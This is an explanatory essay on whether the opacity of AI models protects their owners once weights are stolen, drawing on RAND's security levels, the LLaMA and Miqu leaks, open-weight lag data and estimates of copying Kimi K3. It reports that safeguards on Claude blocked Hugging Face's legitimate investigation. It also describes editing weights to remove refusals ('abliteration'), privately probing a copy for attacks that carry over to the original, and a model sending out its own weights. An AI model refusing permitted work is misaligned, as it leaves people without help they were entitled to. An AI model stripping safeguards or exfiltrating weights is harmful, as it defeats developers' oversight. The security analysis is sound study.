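# Copying and Reverse-Engineering AI Models: Whether Opacity Protects Stolen Weights

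## What a trained model consists of, and what it means to copy, rebuild or explain it

A trained AI model, such as the ones behind ChatGPT and Claude, is a very large set of numbers together with a fixed plan for calculating with them. Anyone who gets the file of numbers can copy it exactly, like any other file. But nobody, including the company that trained the model, can fully explain how the numbers produce its answers, and nobody can easily reproduce the same numbers by repeating the training. Many companies keep their numbers secret and sell only the answers. It is unclear how much the difficulty of understanding a model helps its owner if a thief takes the file or a competitor tries to imitate the answers.

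### The parts of a model

A trained model consists of numbers, called weights or parameters, and an architecture, the plan that fixes which numbers the computer multiplies and adds, and in what order. Most current models use some variant of an architecture called the transformer. Training sets the weights automatically. A program repeatedly runs the model on examples, measures how far the output is off, and shifts every weight slightly in the direction that reduces the error. Running a model means putting a new input through the calculation without changing the weights. Fine-tuning is further training of an existing model on a small set of examples, usually to give it a particular manner or skill.

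People can use a closed model, such as Claude, only through its developer's service. The weights stay on computers the developer controls, and customers' programs send requests and receive answers through an interface called an API. An open-weight model, such as Kimi K3 from the Chinese company Moonshot, is one whose developer publishes the weights, so anyone can download them, run them on their own machines and alter them. In CBS News' *Open-weight AI models are more vulnerable to manipulation and can lack oversight* (2026), the cybersecurity professor Justin Cappos compares a model to a helper. He says some companies "control the interaction you have with the helper", while others offer one that "you just get to take home and do whatever you want with".

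### A network small enough to check by hand

Models of this kind are neural networks, which are built from units. A unit multiplies each of its inputs by a weight, adds the products and a number called the bias, and passes the sum z through a simple rule (Jurafsky and Martin, 2024, *Speech and Language Processing*). A common rule is max(0, z), which outputs z if it is positive and 0 otherwise. Training sets the biases too, so they count among the model's weights.

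Suppose a network has two inputs, x and y, each either 0 or 1, and should output 1 when exactly one of them is 1. Marvin Minsky and Seymour Papert proved in 1969 that no single unit of the simplest kind can do this. A network with two units in the middle and one at the end can. The textbook takes its version from an earlier one by Goodfellow and colleagues:

h1 = max(0, x + y)

h2 = max(0, x + y − 1)

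output = h1 − 2·h2

There are only four possible inputs, so a table covers them all.

| x | y | h1 | h2 | output |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 0 | 1 | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| 1 | 0 | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| 1 | 1 | 2 | 1 | 2 − 2 = 0 |

The entire weights file is nine numbers, two weights and a bias for each unit: 1, 1, 0 for the first middle unit, 1, 1, −1 for the second, and 1, −2, 0 for the output. The rest of the model is its architecture, which consists of two inputs, two middle units that apply the rule max(0, z), and one output.

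### Four things to do with it

Copying the network means writing down the nine numbers. The copy gives the same output as the original for every input, including inputs nobody has tried, and the person copying it doesn't need to know what the network is for. They do need the architecture, because the list 1, 1, 0, 1, 1, −1, 1, −2, 0 is useless to someone who doesn't know which number belongs where.

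Someone who cannot see the numbers can still imitate the network by feeding in the four pairs, noting the answers, and training or designing a different network to match. One such network is h1 = max(0, x − y), h2 = max(0, y − x), output = h1 + h2. It also gives 0, 1, 1, 0, but it computes them differently, by measuring how far apart the two inputs are. On an input the imitator never tried, such as x = 0.5 and y = 0.5, the original gives 1 and the imitation gives 0. Unlike a copy, an imitation that matches the original on every tested input may still differ from it on others.

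Rebuilding means training an equivalent network from examples of the task rather than from the original's answers. The rebuilder may never have had contact with the original. They need the examples, a training program and some skill in using it, because a run that starts from unlucky values can settle on weights that get one of the four cases wrong. A successful run will very likely produce nine weights different from the original's. Jurafsky and Martin point out that even for a single unit that computes a simpler function, such as "both inputs are 1", the weights they print are one of infinitely many sets that would work. Rebuilding a large model requires what people in the industry call know-how, which includes the data, code, methods and staff experience that go into training and improving it.

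The fourth act is to explain in words why the numbers work. The first unit counts how many inputs are 1. The second outputs 1 only when both are. Subtracting twice the second from the first leaves a count of 1 unchanged and reduces a count of 2 to 0. This explanation does more than describe the table, because it lets us predict that changing the −2 to −1 will produce a network that outputs 1 when at least one input is 1. Checking the four input pairs confirms the prediction. *Open Problems in Mechanistic Interpretability* (Sharkey, Batson and colleagues, 2025) defines understanding a network in much this way, as the ability to use knowledge of its mechanisms to predict its behaviour, even on arbitrary inputs, or to reach other practical goals, such as controlling or improving it.

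Reverse-engineering a network's mechanism means working out such an account from the finished network. This is different from reverse-engineering its recipe, which means working out how its maker arrived at the numbers. The nine numbers here are round, which hints that a person chose them, but a file of weights holds no record of the examples its maker used or the attempts that failed.

### Why the acts come apart in a large model

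With three units, one person can do all four things in a few minutes, but with a large model, being able to do one does not mean being able to do the others. Copying hardly changes, since the file is only longer. *Mechanistic Interpretability, Variables, and the Importance of Interpretable Bases* (Olah, 2022) put the largest language models of the time at hundreds of billions of weights. Inspection also remains possible, because whoever holds the file can have a computer print every multiplication on the way to an answer. The printout is of the same kind as "1 times 0, plus 1 times 1", only vastly longer, and a person who has read it is no nearer to knowing why the model gave that answer or what it will give next.

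Part of the difficulty is the number of possible inputs. A table of four rows covers every input to the small network, but a twenty-word prompt drawn from a vocabulary of 50,000 can take about 10^94 forms, and no table could cover a meaningful share of them. An explanation therefore has to be much shorter than the list of cases it covers. Olah, a co-founder of Anthropic, observes that programmers who reverse-engineer software face the same problem. They can get around it because the code is a compact description of everything the program can do. He writes that the weights are a finite description too, "if we can somehow understand them".

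The other part is that a weight means nothing by itself. The −2 in the example makes sense only to someone who already knows that h2 signals that both inputs are 1. Olah compares a weight to a line of code such as y = x + 5, which is meaningless until one knows what x and y stand for. With two middle units, the labels are easy to work out. Nobody has labeled the units in a large model, and many of them respond to several unrelated things, so even dividing the network into sensible parts is difficult. That division is the first of three steps in reverse-engineering, according to Sharkey and colleagues. The other two are describing what each part does and testing whether the description is right.

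Developers are in no better position for having made the model. They design the training process, but in almost all cases, according to Sharkey and colleagues, they do not understand the mechanisms it produces. Amodei, who runs Anthropic, the company that makes Claude, admits the same about his own products in *The Urgency of Interpretability* (2025). He borrows Olah's saying that such systems are "grown more than they are built", and writes that a look inside reveals "vast matrices of billions of numbers". His essay argues for spending more on research into what those numbers do, so he has some reason to stress the ignorance. But the admission is awkward for a company that sells these systems, and the academic review agrees with him.

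### The comparison with compiled software

People have long run, and sometimes pirated, software without understanding how it works. Programmers write source code in a language people can read, and a program called a compiler turns it into a binary, a long string of instructions for the processor. Customers usually receive only the binary. In Olah's version of the analogy between software and neural networks, the weights correspond to the binary, the architecture to the processor, and the intermediate results, such as h1 and h2, to the contents of the computer's memory.

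With software, as with models, inspecting is different from explaining. Standard tools convert a binary into a list of elementary instructions, known as assembly. Nanda writes in *Analogies between Software Reverse Engineering and Mechanistic Interpretability* that this conversion is easy and that the work lies in understanding the assembly. Someone with a complete list of a model's multiplications is in about the same position, because they still have to work out what the multiplications accomplish.

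Software firms write source code and compile it into a binary, but a neural network's weights have no source code behind them. Olah (2023) writes in *Looking Inside Neural Networks with Mechanistic Interpretability* that the developer goes directly from a training objective to the weights, and that there was "never anything like source code in the middle". If a software firm's binary leaks, its engineers can still read the source code to find out why the program does something and change it, while the thief has to work backwards from the binary. A firm whose weights leak has no such text. Its engineers can read their training code, but that code specifies how to adjust the weights, and no line of it corresponds to any particular thing the model does. The firm does keep its know-how, though this helps more with making the next model than with understanding the current one.

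A thief can also alter a model's weights more easily than a binary. Altering a binary without its source code is slow, skilled work, but someone who holds a model's weights can fine-tune them with examples of the desired behaviour, without knowing how the model works. Others edit the weights directly so that the model stops refusing requests, a practice known as "abliteration". CBS News found more than 8,000 models under that label on Hugging Face, a popular site for sharing models. Some of the people who made them may know a little about how refusal works, but none of them needed an explanation of the whole model.

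The claim that weights have no source holds only for weights that come from training. The two-input network had a source, because somebody thought it out. Jurafsky and Martin say that they stipulated its weights, whereas real networks learn theirs. A much larger example appeared in November 2026 in *Replicating and Extending Weight-Space Programming* (Goworek, Hickey and colleagues, 2026). The researchers asked GPT-6 Astra, a language model from OpenAI, to write down the weights of a network that plays a miniature version of the video game Breakout, without any training. Only about 4% of the network's roughly 20,000 weights are nonzero. The researchers then gave the weights, the architecture and the rules of the game to two language models working separately, and forbade them to run the network. Each model turned the weights back into a short Python program, and each program chose the same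 move as the network in all 49,189 game positions tested. In both readings of the weights, two units register the ball's direction, four others work out where it will come down, and the next layer steers the paddle to that spot.

That network was readable because it followed a plan that can be written as rules. By contrast, a network trained on the same game uses nearly all of its weights, and most of them are small. When Goworek and colleagues asked Astra for a network that recognises handwritten digits, a task for which nobody has a neat set of rules, its attempts averaged 50% accuracy, against 97% for a trained network of the same design. These results are preliminary and come from a three-day sprint. The researchers note that most tasks for which people train networks have no rule-based program behind them. Commercial language models, which are the most worth stealing, are an extreme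 case.

### Two things called opacity

People often call these models opaque, and they may mean either of two things. The first, which is opacity in the strict sense, is that nobody can explain in terms a person can follow how the weights produce the model's behaviour. The second, better called secrecy, is that outsiders cannot see the weights because the developer keeps them on machines it controls.

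Opacity and secrecy can occur separately. Anyone can download Kimi K3's weights, but that doesn't mean they understand how the model works. A bank's customers can't see the software on its servers, but the programmers who wrote it can read it. The two-input network is neither opaque nor secret. A closed model such as Claude is both, which is probably why the two are easy to confuse.

Keeping the weights secret stops people from copying a model, but it does much less to stop them from imitating it, since a company cannot sell answers without letting customers see them. Opacity does not prevent anyone from copying or running the file. If it protects the owner at all, it does so later, when someone who already has the weights wants to repair the model, improve it, or learn from it how to make another. The owner has the same difficulty understanding the weights. A single leak can end secrecy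 permanently, whereas opacity would diminish slowly, if at all. Olah suspects that any interesting network is harder to reverse-engineer than the core of the Linux operating system would be for a newcomer, though he thinks the job may be very hard rather than impossible.

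## The view that a copy is all a thief needs

The simplest view is that opacity doesn't protect the owner of stolen weights. A computer can run a model from its weights and architecture whether or not anyone understands it, so someone with a copy has what the developer sells access to. Most people who argue this work on security or sit in Congress, and they want AI companies to guard their weights much more closely.

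Sella Nevo and five co-authors made this case at length in 2024 for RAND, a nonprofit American research organisation. They call the weights an AI company's "crown jewels" because everything expensive in AI development goes into producing them. To train an equivalent model, a rival would need its own data, methods and computing power, and reported training costs were $78 million for OpenAI's GPT-4 and nearly $200 million for Google's Gemini Ultra. A thief with the weights needs only the computing power to run the model and knowledge of its architecture. RAND put the cost of running a model at less than half a cent per thousand tokens (words or pieces of words), so $78 million would pay for more than 15 trillion tokens of answers. RAND considers the architecture harder to keep secret than the weights. It is small enough for an engineer to memorise, and a thief may be able to infer it from the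 structure of the weights.

Two Republican senators, Chuck Grassley and Jim Banks, made the same point more briefly in a letter to nine AI companies on 29 April 2026. *Senator Banks Raises Concerns Over Chinese Espionage Targeting U.S. Artificial Intelligence Sector* (Office of Senator Jim Banks, 2026) includes the letter's standard text. The senators wrote that China obtaining the weights would be less like the theft of a blueprint and "more like the PRC stealing a finished AI product". A thief can use a finished product without the skill needed to build it from a blueprint.

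Ro Khanna, the senior Democrat on the House committee on China, went further in letters of 30 September 2026 to the heads of OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta and SpaceXAI. According to Alper's Reuters report, *Un responsable démocrate de premier plan demande aux entreprises spécialisées dans l'IA*, he wrote that a hostile group with an advanced model's weights could endanger all of humanity, and that China could wipe out the American lead in AI with a single click if it stole them. The politicians offer little argument for this, so the case has to rest on what people can do with a copy.

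### What the holder of a copy can do

The most obvious use for a stolen copy is to run it. It does whatever the original does, with no account, no fee to the developer and no limit on use beyond the capacity of the thief's own computers. The model may even be one the public can't buy. In *Why Steal Model Weights?*, a short and admittedly hasty list of motives, Banerjee considers unreleased models the more attractive target, particularly if the developer is using one internally to speed up its own AI research. A thief could use it for the same kind of research. The thief wouldn't need to understand how the model works to benefit from it, since the developer's own staff can't explain it either and still find it very useful.

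The holder can also fine-tune the copy, for example to remove the developer's safeguards. The developer of a closed model can train it to refuse certain requests, and can also watch for misuse of the service and close accounts. Anthropic closed accounts, according to CBS News, after finding that people had used Claude in ways that could support the development of biological weapons. The developer can't monitor a stolen copy this way. The trained refusals are in the weights, so the copy still has them, but the holder can train them away or edit them out, as the makers of the "abliterated" models on Hugging Face have done thousands of times.

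A copy also gives a thief better material for training other models. Before choosing each token, a language model calculates a probability for every token in its vocabulary. Moonshot AI's Kimi K3 has a vocabulary of about 160,000 tokens, according to the page that accompanies its weights. Someone with the weights can see all of these probabilities at every step, while a customer of a closed model sees only the chosen token and sometimes the probabilities of a few alternatives.

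Suppose the text so far is "The capital of Australia is". The customer sees "Canberra", while the holder of the weights might see probabilities of 93% for Canberra, 4% for Sydney, 1% for Melbourne and almost nothing for "banana". The full list also shows which wrong answers are nearly right. A student model trained to match the list therefore learns more from each example than one trained only on the top word. A thief who finds the stolen model too expensive to run could use these lists to train a smaller one.

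A thief with a copy can also look for the model's weaknesses in private. They can try as many attacks as they like without going through the developer's systems, where staff may notice and cut them off. They can calculate how each small change to an input would affect the output. Because the copy and the original compute the same thing, a request that gets past the copy's safety training should get past the original's too, although filters in the developer's service may still catch it.

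Mindgard, a security company, took a week to bypass the restrictions on the open-weight model Kimi K2.6, and CBS News points out that others could do this without the model's developer, Moonshot, ever knowing. Defenders can use the same access. In July 2026 more than 70 companies, including Google, Microsoft and NVIDIA, signed a letter arguing that open models let people find and fix weaknesses. Dario Amodei of Anthropic replied that he thought it at least as likely that open weights would make safeguards harder to develop. Both sides assume that people can find weaknesses in a model they cannot explain.

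### The size of the file and the cost of running it

Kimi K3 is a useful example for estimating what stealing a large model would involve, because its developer, Moonshot AI, has published its size. The model has 2.8 trillion parameters, and Moonshot AI lists the weights in a format that uses 4 bits per parameter. These estimates assume a 10-gigabit-per-second connection and AI chips with 192 gigabytes of memory each.

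Size of the file: 2.8 trillion × 4 bits = 11.2 trillion bits = 1.4 terabytes

Time to copy it: 11.2 trillion bits ÷ 10 billion bits per second = 1,120 seconds, or about 19 minutes

Chips to hold it: 1,400 gigabytes ÷ 192 gigabytes = 7.3, so at least eight

The files that Moonshot released are somewhat larger, totaling 1.56 terabytes according to Willison (2026) in *moonshotai/Kimi-K3*. This is partly because some of the weights are more precise than the headline format suggests. The chip maker NVIDIA (2026) compared the original with its own version and described the original as having 4-bit "experts", the blocks that make up most of the model, and 16-bit weights in the part called attention. At the real file size, copying takes about 21 minutes and the weights need nine 192-gigabyte chips instead of eight.

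The chips need memory for the text they are processing as well as for the weights. K3 uses 16 of its 896 routed experts for each token, so it computes with only 104 billion of its 2.8 trillion parameters. This saves a lot of arithmetic but no memory, because the next token may need different experts.

Estimates of the equipment needed depend on the assumed speed and number of users. NVIDIA tested its version, a download of about 1.6 terabytes, on eight of its B300 chips. Raymond (2026), in *2.8兆パラメータAI「Kimi K3」公開 動かすには1億円超級サーバが必要？*, estimates that running the model at a usable speed takes 12 to 16 older H200 chips, at a total cost of 100 to 200 million yen, or very roughly a million US dollars. Moonshot recommends 64 chips or more, according to *Kimi K3开源最大的好处，不是给你下载来用* (2026), from the Chinese technology site 爱范儿. That figure is presumably for a company serving many customers at once.

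According to the same article's calculations, holding the files would take at least 25 Mac minis with the largest memory available, and they would be too poorly connected to run the model at a useful speed. So a copy of a model this large is of little use to a lone hobbyist. But a million dollars is a small sum for a company or a government, a little over 1% of what OpenAI reportedly spent on training GPT-4.

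The estimates of 19 or 21 minutes also assume that nobody monitors or restricts the connection. RAND counts the size of large models as an advantage for the defender, since terabytes are harder to take unnoticed than a page of notes. Its list of security measures includes hardware that limits how fast data can leave the place where the weights are stored. At a limit of 10 megabits per second, a thousandth of the speed assumed above, copying K3's files out would take more than 14 days. The experts RAND interviewed argued heatedly about such limits. Some thought they would be extremely useful and cause little inconvenience, while others said they would not work and would badly disrupt legitimate use.

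### Open-weight models as a natural experiment

We can test whether a copy is useful without an explanation, because many people already have copies of models that nobody can fully explain. Anyone who downloads Kimi K3 is in much the same position as a thief, with the weights and the architecture but not the full record of how the model was trained. Moonshot has not released its complete training data or every part of the training process, as Digital Trends' *China’s Moonshot just handed developers a near-frontier AI model to download* notes. If opacity made a copy useless to outsiders, hardly anyone would download these files.

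Businesses use open-weight models heavily. In a joint report with the House committee on China, the House Committee on Homeland Security (2026) found that Chinese open-weight models are "already widely used across the American economy". It attributes this to cost, customisation and performance close to that of the best models. HaystackID, a company that sells legal and records services, describes several cases from the same investigation. DoorDash, the delivery company, uses Kimi K2.6 for the simpler part of its automatic code review and Claude Fable 5 for the harder part. In its own tests, the pair did better than its previous all-Claude arrangement, at lower cost. Airbnb has reportedly used models from the Chinese company Alibaba for customer service. According to the committees' chairmen, the company behind the programming tool Cursor built its Composer 2 model on Kimi K2.5, making a new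 commercial product from someone else's weights.

The chairmen also cite estimates that Chinese models rose from about 1% of the world's AI workloads in late 2024 to about 30% at the end of 2025. They don't say how anyone measured this, so the figures are weak evidence. The individual cases are better evidence, because each involves a company that chose to rely on weights it had not trained, although it had alternatives.

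NVIDIA's version of K3 is a more technical example. Eighteen days after Moonshot released the weights, NVIDIA published a version that converted the experts to a different 4-bit format and cut many of the attention weights from 16 bits to 8. The conversion used general rules for rounding and rescaling numbers, with no further training or sample data. The converted model scored 92.8% on a test of graduate-level reasoning, against 93.2% for the original, and 58.6% on a test of scientific programming, against 58.4%. NVIDIA's engineers could rewrite most of the model and keep its abilities nearly intact without knowing what any particular weight was for.

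Sometimes a copy is more useful than access to a better model. When OpenAI's agents broke into its servers, Hugging Face wanted AI help with the investigation. CBS News reports that the safeguards on Claude's most advanced versions misclassified the work as an attack and blocked it, so Hugging Face turned to open-weight models.

A thief would have a harder start than these users. Moonshot publicly describes K3's architecture and recommends software for running it, but NVIDIA still had to write a compatibility patch before the usual software would run its version properly. Someone who stole a closed model with an unpublished architecture would have to write or steal the software to run it. A good team could probably manage, since they could make the calculation run correctly and efficiently without knowing why it gives good answers.

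### The leaks of LLaMA and Miqu

Leaks are rarer than open releases. In 2024, RAND knew of one case, "and arguably two", in which one of the most capable models of its time had permanently leaked. The clear case is Meta's language model LLaMA. Meta had been sending the weights to researchers who applied for them, and in March 2023 someone posted a copy online. Within about a week, a programmer named Georgi Gerganov had released software that ran a version of the model on an ordinary laptop, and others were soon fine-tuning the model.

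Miqu, a model that appeared on Hugging Face in January 2024, is an arguable case. Arthur Mensch, chief executive of the French company Mistral, confirmed that it was an old Mistral model and said that an employee of a customer with early access had leaked it. Users converted the file into other formats and merged the model with others.

The people who got these files understood them no better than anyone else, and this didn't hinder them. But both companies had already shared the weights outside the company, so the leaks are poor evidence of how easily someone could steal a model from a company that keeps every copy on its own machines.

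### How well the laboratories guard the weights

The evidence on that question is mostly expert judgement. RAND interviewed about thirty experts, including security staff at AI companies and government specialists, and listed 38 attack vectors, meaning ways to reach the weights or help someone reach them. They range from unpatched software and stolen passwords to bribery, extortion, compromised suppliers and armed break-ins, and include two ways of approximating a model from its answers. RAND included an attack if it had succeeded in the real world, if several experts knew of secret uses, or if most experts thought it likely to appear soon. RAND's main conclusion is that a company must defend against all these attacks at once. Excellent software security will not protect the weights if an employee with access takes a bribe, or if a forgotten copy sits on a less protected machine.

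RAND then defined five security levels according to the attackers each should stop.

| Level | Attackers it should be able to stop |
|---|---|
| SL1 | Amateurs, and experienced hackers who are not aiming at anyone in particular |
| SL2 | Professional hackers making a moderate or opportunistic effort |
| SL3 | Criminal syndicates, industrial spies and disloyal employees |
| SL4 | The ordinary operations of the leading state hacking groups |
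| SL5 | The few operations to which the most capable states give top priority |

SL3 requires two independent layers of security, SL4 four and SL5 eight. At SL5 the weights are kept on a network with no connection to the outside world, except where the company needs them to serve customers. RAND wrote that nobody could yet reach this level. The experts agreed fairly well about the lower levels but hardly at all about the highest. Some believed SL3 would be enough against everyone, while others believed nothing would seriously hinder a top-priority operation by a major state.

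AI companies do not announce which security level (SL) they have reached. Thiergart (2025), a leader of an industry group working towards SL5, estimated in the May 2025 talk *Security* that most of the leading laboratories were finishing SL2 and moving into SL3, a few advanced ones might have started on parts of SL4, and some were well below that. This informal, personal estimate is about a year and a half old, and the companies may have improved since.

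According to Democrats on the House Select Committee on the CCP, Yusuf Mahmood of the America First Policy Institute, another outsider, told a House hearing that the United States is "not in a position to safeguard our model weights" if the Chinese Communist Party decides to steal them. Congress does not seem to have detailed information either. Grassley and Banks asked each company how many people have privileged access to its weights and whether it believes it can keep them from Chinese spies. They also asked what the company would tell the government if one of its models tried to send the weights out. Thiergart compares that danger to a disloyal employee.

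### Why so few thefts are known

Few thefts of model weights are known, Alper writes, although OpenAI and Anthropic have reported many cases of Chinese companies training on their models' answers. One might expect more thefts if weights are so valuable and so poorly guarded.

RAND's explanation is that outsiders hear about only a fraction of attacks, and least of all about the most skilled. Most long-running intrusions by advanced groups go undiscovered for years. Many of the national security experts RAND interviewed said the vast majority of major state operations they knew of had never become public. A state would also have reason to keep a stolen model to itself. Banerjee points out that if a thief published the model or sold access to it, the owner could recognise it, for example by having trained it beforehand to respond to a secret phrase. A government that used the model quietly would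 avoid being exposed this way and the diplomatic trouble that would follow.

So we would expect to hear about a theft mainly when someone posts the file online, as happened with LLaMA and Miqu. The shortage of further cases suggests that activists and careless insiders rarely get hold of the best closed models. It is much weaker evidence about spies, because a secret theft by a state would look about the same from outside as no theft at all. For the same reason, those who fear such thefts can't treat the lack of reports as evidence that they have happened.

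Potential thieves may also want weights less than RAND and the senators suppose, which would undercut the description of weights as crown jewels. Banerjee doubts that a thief could make money by selling access to a stolen model, since the original developer has more chips and lower costs. If open-weight models are only a few months behind the best closed ones, a stolen model is only slightly better than one the thief could get for free. And a company that can get much of what it wants by training on the outputs of a rival's model has less reason to risk a break-in. The House Committee on Homeland Security attributes much of China's apparent progress in AI to capabilities extracted from American models. These reasons don't apply to an unreleased model far ahead of the rest, or to someone who wants a leading model without its safeguards.

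Whether a copy is all a thief needs depends on the thief's goal. Someone who wants to use a powerful model in secret, and can get the chips, needs little else. Erasing the American lead, which Khanna claimed China could do with one click, would take more. China would need enough computing power to run the stolen model on a large scale, and at the same hearing Kyle Chan of the Brookings Institution ranked access to computing power among the major issues. China would also have to keep up afterwards, since the stolen copy would stay the same while the model's owner trained the next one.

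How much the file itself would help with that is disputed. Banerjee believes that weights reveal the architecture and little else about how the developer made the model. In *Securing AI Algorithmic Insights*, RAND's follow-up to the 2024 report, Brass-Gershovich, Steratore and colleagues (2026) think that weights can reveal some of the innovations behind them. But they treat the developer's know-how as a separate asset, spread across code, documents, conversations and people's memories, and a thief who copies the weights leaves most of it behind.

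## The view that a copy without the know-how soon loses its value

Some people accept that a thief can run and alter a stolen model but doubt that the theft does the owner lasting harm. To keep up with the developer, the thief would have to know how to make the next model, and they can't learn that from the weights. On this view, opacity gives the owner some protection, because a thief who could read weights the way programmers read source code could learn what makes the model good and build on it.

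Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher, took this view of the models of the time. In June 2024 he wrote in the *Lock Down the Labs* section of *Situational Awareness* that "stealing GPT-4 without the underlying recipe doesn't do that much for the CCP". He was more worried about what he called algorithmic secrets, the discoveries that let a company train a better model on the same chips. He thought they would be worth as much to China as having a computing cluster at least ten times larger.

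Sam Altman, who runs OpenAI, seems relaxed about imitation for a related reason. According to 龙's *Altman复盘OpenAI最艰难一年*, he told the podcast *Invest Like the Best* that rivals training on his models' answers were not among his ten biggest worries. He has always assumed that good, cheap models would exist, and he expects huge sales volume to pay for training as long as OpenAI's models are better and cheaper. He was not talking about stolen weights, which might worry him more, and he admitted that he may be overconfident about OpenAI's next models.

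### What the know-how is worth

Brass-Gershovich and colleagues write that weights give a thief something to use immediately, while a new training method gives "the capacity to build frontier AI". One of their examples is reinforcement learning from human feedback, which uses people's judgements of a model's answers to train it further. A thief who stole this method before its inventors published it would have had no model to run, but could have used it to improve every language model they trained from then on.

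They also cite research on how fast methods improve. Between 2012 and 2023, the computing power needed to bring a language model to a given level of performance halved about every eight months. A rival whose methods stood still would fall behind at the same rate, and would need this many times as much computing power as the leaders to get the same result:

After one year: 2^(12/8) ≈ 2.8

After two years: 2^(24/8) = 8

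Aschenbrenner's figure for the trend, half an order of magnitude a year, gives about 3.2 and 10.

Real rivals do their own research. The Chinese company DeepSeek trained models that competed with leading American ones on several tests, reportedly with about a tenth of the computing power and budget. Brass-Gershovich and colleagues attribute this at least partly to better methods. They add that DeepSeek's figure of $5.6 million covers only the final training run, and that analysts put its total hardware spending at well over $500 million. DeepSeek illustrates how valuable know-how can be, but also that a competitor can develop some of it itself.

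Know-how is also harder to use than weights. A thief without the chips, data and engineers to apply a training method can do little with it except sell it to someone who has them. A criminal group would therefore get more out of a stolen model, while a national laboratory that already trains large models might well prefer the method.

### An analogy from nuclear weapons

The argument about know-how is older than today's AI. In *Tacit Knowledge, Weapons Design, and the Uninvention of Nuclear Weapons*, MacKenzie and Spinardi (1995) use the history of how nuclear weapons spread and designers' recollections to argue that designing them depends on tacit knowledge, which exists in people rather than in "words, equations, or diagrams". They conclude that if design work stopped and the designers had no successors to teach, the world would in an important but qualified sense have uninvented the bomb.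 Building it again would be closer to reinventing it than to copying it. They define the opposite, explicit knowledge, as knowledge that people can put into words or symbols and pass on in documents or computer files (quoted in Physics Today's *Learning to build the bomb*).

Their subject is weapons, so the argument applies to AI only by analogy, and part of it carries over. Brass-Gershovich and colleagues say that some of an AI company's know-how may exist only as tacit knowledge in its experts' minds. For example, an engineer who has trained several large models may have learned which warning signs to ignore without writing this down. But some of the most valuable discoveries are easy to put into words. Participants in the RAND workshop said that an idea as important as the transformer's attention mechanism could leak through an overheard phone call or party conversation.

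There is also evidence that tacit knowledge matters less for designing a bomb than one might think. Nautilus' *How Three Students Designed an Atomic Bomb* describes the Nth Country Experiment, in which an American weapons laboratory asked three young physicists with no experience of nuclear weapons to design one using only unclassified information. They succeeded, though only on paper. As Dennis points out in *Tacit Knowledge as a Factor in the Proliferation of WMD*, a country that wants a real bomb also needs enriched uranium or plutonium, processing plants, specialists in materials and electronics, and somewhere to test it.

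Someone who steals a model's weights has the finished product and can duplicate it for almost nothing, whereas someone who steals a bomb design still has to build the bomb. Aschenbrenner himself asks readers to imagine the Nazis obtaining an exact duplicate of every atomic bomb made at Los Alamos. The nuclear analogy is therefore relevant to whether a thief can make the next model, but it is little help in judging what they can do with the one they stole.

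### How fast the lead disappears

A stolen model keeps its abilities but loses its advantage as the models that anyone can download improve. In May 2026 Epoch AI, a research organisation that combines many tests into a single capabilities index, reported that the best open-weight models had trailed the best closed ones by an average of four months since January. The average gap was 8 points on the index, about the difference between OpenAI's GPT-5 and GPT-5.5. Epoch AI had earlier estimated a lag of three months and a gap of around 7 points, about the difference between OpenAI's o3 and GPT-5.

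We can use these comparisons to estimate how long a thief's advantage would last. OpenAI's models gained about 15 points (7 + 8) between o3, released in April 2025, and GPT-5.5, released in spring 2026, or roughly 1.25 points a month. Suppose a thief takes the best closed model, and both the free models and the owner's models then improve at that rate.

| Months after the theft | Points ahead of the best free model | Points behind the owner's newest model |
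|---|---|---|
| 0 | 8 | 0 |
| 2 | 5.5 | 2.5 |
| 4 | 3 | 5 |
| 6 | 0.5 | 7.5 |
| 8 | −2 | 10 |

The lead disappears after 8 ÷ 1.25 = 6.4 months. Epoch AI's figure is shorter, at four months, and is the time since a closed model scored as well as the best free model does now. At a steady 1.25 points a month, closed models would have gained only 5 points in four months, not 8, so they had probably just made a larger jump than usual. Four to six and a half months seems a reasonable estimate of how long a lead in general ability lasts.

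Other measurements give a somewhat wider range. *How far behind is open-source AI?* (yaroslavvb, 2026) used a different index and found that the open-weight model GLM-5.2 matched a closed model from 3.4 months earlier. In October 2026, Epoch AI's *Open-weight models* gave a lag of six to seven months for cyber capabilities and about seven months for reasoning about how to assemble IKEA furniture. *How far behind are open models*, an analysis posted on the forum LessWrong, found that public tests understate the gap by almost a factor of two compared with private ones. If that applied fully to Epoch AI's index, its four-month lag would become almost eight. But private testers often use outside companies to host the open models, and poor hosting may have lowered those models' scores.

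So a single stolen copy probably gives its holder a three-to-eight-month advantage over someone who downloads a free model. That is a short time for a company competing for customers. Such a short advantage is also a strong argument against Khanna's claim that one theft could wipe out the American lead in AI, at least if the thief can only use the copy.

The short lag is also a problem for the know-how argument. If the knowledge needed to build a leading model were scarce, the companies that publish their weights would not be so close behind. Aschenbrenner wrote in 2024 that the leading companies had stopped publishing their methods, and he predicted that a few American ones would pull far ahead of open models unless their secrets leaked. On Epoch AI's figures, they have not pulled far ahead. Other companies may have obtained leaked secrets, made the same discoveries themselves, or learned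 from the closed models' answers.

The two halves of the argument are in tension. If know-how is hard to get, free models will take a long time to catch up, and a stolen copy will keep its lead for longer. If free models catch up within months, the copy soon loses its lead, but know-how doesn't protect the developer for long either. Sytsma (2026), in *The Economics of AI Counterproliferation*, expects the cost of reproducing an AI capability to keep falling after someone demonstrates it, because hardware improves, methods become more efficient and knowledge spreads.

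### Whether anyone can run a bare weights file

A thief first has to get the model to run. Weights are useless without the architecture, as the two-input network showed, and the developer of a closed model may never have published its design. Someone asked in a LessWrong discussion, *How useful could stolen AI model weights be without knowing the architecture*, whether a thief could work out the design of an unreleased model from the file alone or would end up with an "inferior bizarro model".

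A weights file is not usually one long list. It is divided into blocks of numbers called tensors, each with a size and often a name that describes its job. Suppose a stolen file includes these blocks (the example is invented, but the sizes are realistic):

| Name | Size | What the thief can infer |
|---|---|---|
| embedding | 160,000 × 8,192 | There are 160,000 tokens in the vocabulary, and the model represents each by 8,192 numbers |
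| layer 1, query | 8,192 × 8,192 | The layer uses attention, in which the model compares a "query" from the current token with "keys" from earlier ones |
| layer 1, key | 1,024 × 8,192 | Keys are an eighth the size of queries, so several queries share each key, a common way to save memory |
| layer 1, router | 896 × 8,192 | The layer chooses among 896 experts |

If the names run up to "layer 80", the model has 80 layers. An engineer who knows the published designs would recognise most of the model's structure in an afternoon. Even without names, they could work out much of it from the sizes of the blocks and their order in the file.

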